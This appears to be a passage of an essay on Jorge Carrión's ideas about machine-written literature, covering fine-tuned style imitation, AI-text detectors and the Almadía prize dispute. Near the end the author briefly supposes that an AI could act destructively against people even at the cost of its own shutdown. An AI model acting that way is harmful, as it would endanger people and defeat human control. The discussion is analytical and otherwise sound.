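Carrión's claim was already wrong about GPT-2 when he made it. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from that model, including names and phone numbers. This doesn't mean that his own book contains copied passages. In Part 02 the repetition penalty makes long copies unlikely, because almost any 37-word Spanish passage repeats *de* or *la*. In Part 01 copying would be harder to detect, because Google Translate would make a passage copied from an English website look like new Spanish prose.

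### Can training give a model a style?

Carrión told Marcuzzi that GPT-3 and GPT-4 do not distinguish literary from non-literary text or good words from bad ones. He expected fine-tuning to change that and predicted that people would refine later models "with literary ambition, with a poetic tone".

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested something very close to this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Annie Ernaux, and asked for passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. The human competitors were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. In the first round, these writers competed against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages.

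For the second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the test passages out of the training.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means readers tended to choose the AI passage and a value below 1 means they tended to choose the human one.

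| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Better written? | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The trained writers reversed their preference. By the study's estimate, they would choose the fine-tuned passage 74% of the time for style and 58% of the time for quality. The models' passages overlapped very little with the originals, so copying does not explain the result.

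The result strongly supports Carrión's prediction but fits less well with his remark to Marcuzzi that the texts used to refine a model matter more than the base model. Taller Estampa also trained a model on one author's books, and got text that its own author could not follow. The main difference is probably that GPT-4o was a far stronger base model, although the two projects also used different training methods and settings.

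The study doesn't refute his claim that GPT cannot develop ideas, because every prompt described in detail what should happen in the passage and the model only had to write the sentences. The comparison was also uneven because the fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers received 20 samples. Each of the 30 models contributed only one passage, so the study doesn't show whether any of them could keep up the style for a whole chapter.

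The first round suggests that language models have a style of their own, in the sense that others can recognise it. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning replaced the models' default style with someone else's. The trained writers disliked the passages that Pangram rated most machine-like, partly because those passages were full of clichés.

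*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with some writers who were shaken to learn that they had preferred the machine's writing. Many of them then argued that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention than in the quality of the result.

### What he keeps for people

Carrión had taken a similar position in March 2023, when he told Marcuzzi that algorithms cannot have fun and have no humour or irony, and that making the book with Taller Estampa had been in part a party and a ritual. He also said that people make connections that aren't obvious, and gave the example of his own article about FC Barcelona, which was suspected of having paid referees. He thought an algorithm could have written the first half, but the article then turned to a different crisis in football, which is that a match lasts 90 minutes and people can now concentrate for only a few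 seconds.

Whether a program can enjoy itself is a question about experience, which can't be answered from a printed text. A text can still be funny, because that depends on its readers, who may laugh at something that nobody enjoyed writing.

The claim about connections is the easiest to test, and Carrión's own experience counts against it. One of the machine's metaphors had moved him, and a good metaphor makes a connection that isn't obvious. The book offers weaker evidence than it could. Grande Rosales says its questions are meant to find links between apparently unrelated things, such as Prometheus and Frankenstein, but Mary Shelley had already stated that link in her subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*.

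### A language of their own

Carrión claims on page 47 that algorithms already write better than we do, but in their own language ("Los algoritmos ya escriben mejor que nosotros, pero en su propio lenguaje"). He says people see only a babbling or childish translation of it.

Yagmour Figuera takes this language to be program code, which ChatGPT writes in and then translates into Spanish or English. That isn't how a language model works. When GPT-2 continues a sentence, it turns each token into a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest version). Successive layers of arithmetic change those numbers until they yield the scores for the next token. Programmers wrote the code that runs this arithmetic, and that code is the same whether the output is a poem or a recipe.

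Carrión's sentence makes more sense if the "language" is the numbers. They do hold more than the reader sees, because they include the probabilities of the tokens the program did not pick. But the model produces one token at a time, so the Spanish sentence is the first version of the text rather than a translation of an earlier one. It is also hard to see what "better" could mean for a list of numbers, except that it leads to better Spanish.

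### Errors as creativity

Yagmour Figuera has a stronger argument about mistakes. He thinks critics judge machines by an idea of creativity they made to fit people. He points out that people also learn from a tradition and recombine what they find in it. Machines do this in their own way, and their invented facts, stray English words and garbled sentences are part of it. These would be faults in a reference work, but in literature they can surprise readers, much as Dada and surrealism did, and remind them that the technology is less perfect than companies make it look.

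He is replying to Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler, who argue in *The Nooscope Manifested* (2020) that machine learning cannot go beyond its training data. They say it detects styles in the data and then improvises at random within them. Yagmour Figuera objects that this makes the systems sound too logical, and cites hallucinations as evidence that they are not.

But hallucinations fit Pasquinelli and Joler's description rather well. *The Devil's Code*, the novel that GPT-3 credited to Carolyn Meinel, is improvisation within a style. Their claim has a weakness too, since it is hard to say where the limits are. A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so only settings such as top-k rule a sentence out completely. Pasquinelli and Joler can say that a model is very unlikely to produce a really new style, but so are most human writers.

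Treating errors as creativity also implies that GPT-2 is more creative than GPT-4o, because it makes more mistakes, and that each improvement makes a model less creative. Yagmour Figuera partly avoids this problem by giving weight to Carrión's decision to leave some of the errors in. GPT-3 would have put the word "mirror" into a Spanish paragraph for any user, but most would have corrected it.

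## What does he expect machine writing to do to literature, and has it happened?

Carrión did not expect the mistakes to last. He says in the book that GPT-4 or GPT-5 might produce texts nobody could distinguish from human writing (p. 41, quoted by Grande Rosales). He described what he expected to follow in interviews in 2023 and in *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*, which he wrote a week after GPT-4 came out that March.

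### Formulaic genres first

Carrión told Marcuzzi that algorithms would first match people in academic essays, bestsellers, Instagram poetry and self-help. He thinks these genres repeat formulas with tiny variations and leave no room for experiment. His own doctoral thesis, published as an academic book, had fewer readers than anything else he has published, and he decided never to write another academic book. In *Scenarios of the Imminent Future* he adds that academics must produce what their contracts require and commercial novelists must publish as often as the market demands, so both have a reason to let a program write pages for them.

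This fits how a language model works, since a formula is a sequence of words that the training text has made probable. But an academic essay also has to be right, which is harder than imitating its form, and GPT-3 had invented book titles.

Literary prose also gave way sooner than his order suggests, at least in short passages, as the 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues showed.

### Translators, personalised books and dead authors

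Carrión expects translators of manuals, academic papers, self-help and commercial bestsellers to become revisers. He sees no point in typing out a text word by word when it has no metaphors or layers of meaning. A program would produce the draft, and the translator would check it for misread words, incoherence and false data before finalizing the style. In December 2023 he told University of Geneva students that many translators already worked this way and preferred it. Grande Rosales, writing in 2025, treats AI as fully part of editing, style correction and translation. Neither gives figures, and Carrión does not discuss how this affects translators' pay.

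Carrión expects personalised books to go beyond the children's books that already include the child's name. A language model can vary the whole story, and a professional can then polish it. He expects advertisers to then pay to place their products in stories according to each reader's consumer profile.

Carrión bases his expectations for dead authors on film, where studios already bring back dead actors, and on publishing, where heirs already license other writers to continue a series, as Stieg Larsson's did with David Lagercrantz. A model trained on Agatha Christie could produce several new Poirot novels a year. The 2025 experiment makes this more technically plausible, though no model in it had to sustain a murder plot for 200 pages.

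### Two circuits, as in chess

Carrión's broadest forecast is that the book market will split as chess, go and poker have, with one circuit where people play each other and another where they play machines (p. 152 of the published extract). He expects the most interesting work to come from the area in between, with "cyborg teams", books of unclear origin and pseudonyms that make readers suspicious. "Will the next Elena Ferrante be an algorithm?" he asks, referring to the pseudonymous Italian novelist. He also expects prizes to go to authors who have secretly used neural networks.

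The comparison with chess has limits. Chess organisers can keep the circuits apart because arbiters can watch and search the players, but nobody watches a novelist write. In 1998 Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams that each paired a human with a computer, but programs later became so strong that a human partner adds little. If literature followed the same course, Carrión's area in between would be temporary.

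The forecast about pseudonyms came true in about two years. *Hipnocracia* ("Hypnocracy"), supposedly by a Chinese philosopher named Jianwei Xun, is about a form of power that works by multiplying stories instead of suppressing the truth. In April 2025 readers learned that Xun did not exist and that Andrea Colamedici had made the book with two AI platforms. The book was already acclaimed by then, according to *¿La inteligencia artificial también es filósofa?*, in which three Chilean academics discuss the case. *Hipnocracia* had the mixed team, unclear origin and invented name that Carrión had described.

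### Platforms and the single work

Carrión believes that changes in culture since the 1990s prepared the way for machine writing. His account starts with the founding of Google in 1998 (pages 153 to 156 of the extract). Digitisation turned songs, films and books into files, and a few companies came to organise and distribute them. Serial formats then spread from television to podcasts, memes and playlists.

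Platforms favour series because a channel or a show with many seasons holds people's attention for longer and produces more data about them. Algorithms use that data to decide what people see next. As a result, individual works and artists lose importance to series, franchises and catalogues. Carrión says it makes no difference to Amazon Prime Video whether the creator is David Simon, who made *The Wire*, or Kim Kardashian.

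He argues that literature has gone through the same changes, so artificial intelligence will eventually produce excellent literature. He mentions the Google Books cameras that photographed 1,000 pages an hour and the archives that now hold millions of poems, scripts, reviews and songs.

Digitisation explains where the training text came from, and serial formats might explain why people would accept machine writing, since a reader who wants the twentieth book in a series may not mind who wrote it. But neither shows that a machine will write well. Serial fiction is also much older than the platforms. Dickens became famous by publishing in instalments.

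There is also evidence that readers still care a great deal about the individual author. Eandi Cuttica (2026), in *Com reconeixerem un escriptor després d’Almadía*, argues that a novel or painting has value because somebody with a name, a career and ideas of their own made it. He was writing about a dispute over a literary prize, which is the best available test of Carrión's forecast about secret use.

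### The Almadía prize

In July 2026 the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas won the first Almadía Ventosa-Arrufat International Short Novel Prize with *Donde el agua trabaja* ("Where the Water Works"). The prize, from the Mexican publisher Almadía, pays a €20,000 advance on royalties. *Según Pangram, 'Donde el agua trabaja' de David Silva Rojas es IA* (de Luis, 2026) reports that the novel beat more than 2,200 others. The jurors were Mónica Ojeda, Selva Almada and Cristina Rivera Garza, whose idea of disappropriation Carrión mentions in his introduction.

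On 23 October the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that the detection program Pangram had classified 99% of the novel as AI-generated. The next day, Gigena (2026) reported in *Polémica por otra novela premiada por un prestigioso jurado* that Almadía had cancelled the book's presentations in Spain and promised a detailed review. Silva Rojas denied using AI and stood by a statement he had signed to that effect, according to Qué!'s *Almadía revisará la «novela escrita con IA» que premió* (2026).

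Almadía upheld the prize in November. Cuarto Poder's *Donde el agua trabaja no fue escrita con IA* reports that Silva Rojas gave the publisher material from the writing process, and that technologists, lawyers and forensic linguists took part in the review. Almadía asked *El País* for an apology, saying the newspaper had not always distinguished a suspicion from a proven fact. It also objected to letting companies from the "global north" decide whether Latin American writing is authentic.

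Eandi Cuttica points out that the publisher did not show any drafts, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion. On 25 November, in *Literatura e Inteligencia Artificial*, Marco (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that the novel was written with AI. He used Pangram and two other tools, Tarfe and Binoculars.

### How reliable are the detectors?

Pérez Colomé and Llaneras (2026) explain in *Can one AI tell if another has written a novel?* that Pangram divides a text into segments and labels each one human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It labelled 99% of the text, which runs to more than 25,000 words, as AI-generated. This figure is not the probability that a machine wrote the book.

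Pérez Colomé and Llaneras work for *El País*, which made the allegation, but they cite evidence from outside the newspaper. In at least seven independent evaluations, Pangram wrongly flagged between 0% and 0.2% of human texts. The literature professor Steven Mollmann combined 17 studies and counted 49 false alarms in 36,282 human texts, or 0.14%.

The probability that Silva Rojas wrote the book himself depends on both that rate and the share of entries that were machine-written, which nobody knows. If the organisers had run 2,200 entries through Pangram and it had caught every machine-written one, it would also have flagged about three novels written by people. Those three would be among 25 flagged novels if 1% of the entries were machine-written, and among 113 if 5% were.

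Random mistakes would not affect nearly every segment of a text as long as a novel. A systematic mistake could, if the writer's prose happened to resemble a chatbot's throughout. El Español's *Pangram, el detector de IA que fiscaliza obras y cancela autores* (2026) raises the general worry that a "not infallible" program now polices literature.

Part of the distrust comes from older detectors. In *La literatura y la inteligencia artificial*, Herrerías (2026) explains that they relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, raised to the power −1/n.

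perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of one hundredth. The old detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, so they also flagged classics, journalism and academic prose, which are predictable for other reasons. A model may even have memorised a classic.

Pangram is a neural network trained to tell human texts from AI texts, including some that Pangram generates for the training. It uses punctuation, rhythm and the way sentences follow one another. Tarfe uses stylometry, the statistical study of writing habits. Binoculars still uses perplexity but corrects it with a second language model, so that a strange subject does not by itself make a text look human. Because the three tools work differently, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among three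 runs of Pangram would be.

Herrerías also tried Pangram himself, on some paragraphs of the novel that a Mexican department store had posted online as a sample. He compared them with one of his own articles, a recent article by Patricio Pron and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. A book reviewer on YouTube had suggested that the novel imitates the speech of a machine, so Herrerías added poems that Belén Gache wrote in the voice of a robot. The same reviewer had suggested that Pangram does not recognise the voices of marginalised Latin Americans, so he added an interview with Teresita Antazú, a leader of the Yanesha people of Peru. Of all these texts, only the novel stood out in Pangram's results.

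Five comparison texts are too few to answer Almadía's objection about Latin American writing. A few hundred unpublished Latin American novels from before 2020 would make a proper test, since no chatbot could have written them and Pangram could not have trained on them.

The detector results are strong evidence, but Silva Rojas denies the allegation and the material that might clear him is not public. This case therefore does not confirm Carrión's forecast, though secret use could make the forecast come true without anyone knowing. In the nearest confirmed case, which was not quite secret, the Japanese novelist Rie Kudan said in January 2024, after winning the Akutagawa Prize, that about 5% of her book was ChatGPT's wording.

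People are clearly now suspicious that writers use AI. *¿Escritores o impostores?*, a column in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, mentions a second work that people suspect of AI use, this one honoured by a jury in France. Eandi Cuttica describes students who run their own essays through an AI detector before handing them in, and writers who deliberately write worse to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

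### Committees, detectors and a basic income

In March 2023, Carrión suggested that literary prizes, academic journals and publishers should all use detectors for machine-written text. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had just received a flood of machine-written stories, and he thought it very likely that people were already entering thousands of such texts for prizes.

His proposal lacks a procedure for accused authors, as the Almadía dispute shows. Herrerías thinks authors should be able to appeal, perhaps by presenting earlier versions, file metadata and working notes. Detectors also miss people who take more trouble. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram missed nearly all the passages written by fine-tuned models. Using Pangram to screen prize entries would mainly catch authors who paste in a chatbot's standard prose.

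Carrión supports letting machines compete for some prizes. He praises Japan's Hoshi prize for science fiction, which accepts human and non-human authors, and Argentina's Itaú prize for digital stories, which was preparing a category for AI. This fits his two circuits, because a detector only makes sense where the rules exclude machines.

He also wants every publishing house, museum, school and newspaper to have an ethics committee that judges how a use of AI would affect its workers. His model is the Juan March Foundation in Spain, which assesses the possible effect on its staff before it adopts a new use of AI. But he notes that Microsoft dismissed its ethics team as part of 10,000 job cuts while investing $10 billion in GPT. Ethics committees offer workers little protection if management can dismiss them, which is a good reason for his other demand, that states and international institutions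 set up regulators.

In Geneva he applied the same thinking to social networks. He regards Facebook, TikTok and Twitter as media companies and wants the law to make them moderate what they publish, as a newspaper does with readers' comments. In his view, language models make this more urgent because bots can pose as people and post text from the models that nobody has checked. When he said this at a round table, some experts thought he was defending censorship. He wants social networks to follow the example of Netflix, which chooses what it shows. But a social network handles vastly more posts than Netflix's thousands of titles, so programs would have to make most of the decisions.

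His economic proposals are less developed. He wants companies to return profits to writers, a basic income, and new copyright rules. A basic income would avoid the need to work out whose sentences contributed to a given answer, which nobody can do. But it would pay everyone the same, including people who have never published, so it would not return anything to writers in particular. Authors did win some money in 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That money was compensation for piracy, not a share of profits.

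### Nearer to dystopia

Carrión has become gloomier since 2023, but he still blames people more than machines. In March 2023 he told Marcuzzi that the spirit of the age was coexistence, and that new technology always eliminates some professions and creates others. By December he had no plans to write with AI. He told the Geneva students that it was neither good nor bad by design, and that the danger lay in who would control it. His example was *Sports Illustrated*, which he said had published articles written with ChatGPT to save 100 dollars. He also thought that GPT-4 wrote better than 90% of Spaniards, and that people might improve their writing by correcting its drafts.

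He made the same point in Chile, in an interview published as La Tercera's *Jorge Carrión*. Its headline comes from his remark that the enemy is the men and women who make the decisions, not AI or robots. The interview probably dates from June 2024. He gave it on his first visit to Chile in ten years, and the programme in Plataforma Arte & Medios' *Ficciones generativas* lists him as speaking in Santiago on 12 and 13 June, at an exhibition whose newest work by him is from 2024.

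In September 2026, while in Ecuador for the Guayaquil book fair, Carrión told the newspaper *El Comercio* that reality lies between utopia and dystopia but is now closer to dystopia. He warned about dependence, because platforms try to keep people interacting with a chatbot much as social networks did with endless scrolling (Jiménez, 2026, *Jorge Carrión, en entrevista con EL COMERCIO*). He also mentioned the energy and water that AI uses, and suggested that people decide for themselves which uses they need. He advised journalists to ask a chatbot for its sources and then check them.

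He argued that AI could not exterminate humanity because it still depends on people to maintain its data centres and energy sources. That argument holds only as long as people do this work, and companies are trying to automate more and more of it. Even while AI depends on people, it could do great harm, because it needs only the technicians who maintain it and could act destructively even if that led to its own shutdown.

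Carrión also pointed out that stories since *Frankenstein* have shown artificial life rebelling against its creators. These stories may explain why the idea is familiar, but they don't show whether it is true. In his own *Membrana*, the AI narrators turn out to have exterminated humanity, and he told the Geneva students that he did not know this when he began writing in the narrators' voice.

### Fascinated by what he attacks

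Grande Rosales calls *Los campos electromagnéticos* the utopian reverse of *Membrana*. In it, as in his earlier books on Amazon and viral culture, Carrión denounces "tecnooptimismo corporativo" (corporate techno-optimism) and "imperialismo digital" (digital imperialism), so she finds his fascination with algorithmic literature paradoxical, if not contradictory. She quotes his answer from page 133, a call to hack the system.

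A writer can be fascinated by a program and still oppose its owner, just as a film critic can love films and dislike the studios. It is less clear whether the book hacks anything. Part 02 arguably does, because Taller Estampa got GPT-2 to write nonsense in the style of one Spanish essayist. On page 131, Carrión describes the result as coming from a machine that its makers had designed for another purpose. For Part 01 he only sent prompts to GPT-3, as any user could, and the distortion is mostly in the stray English words.
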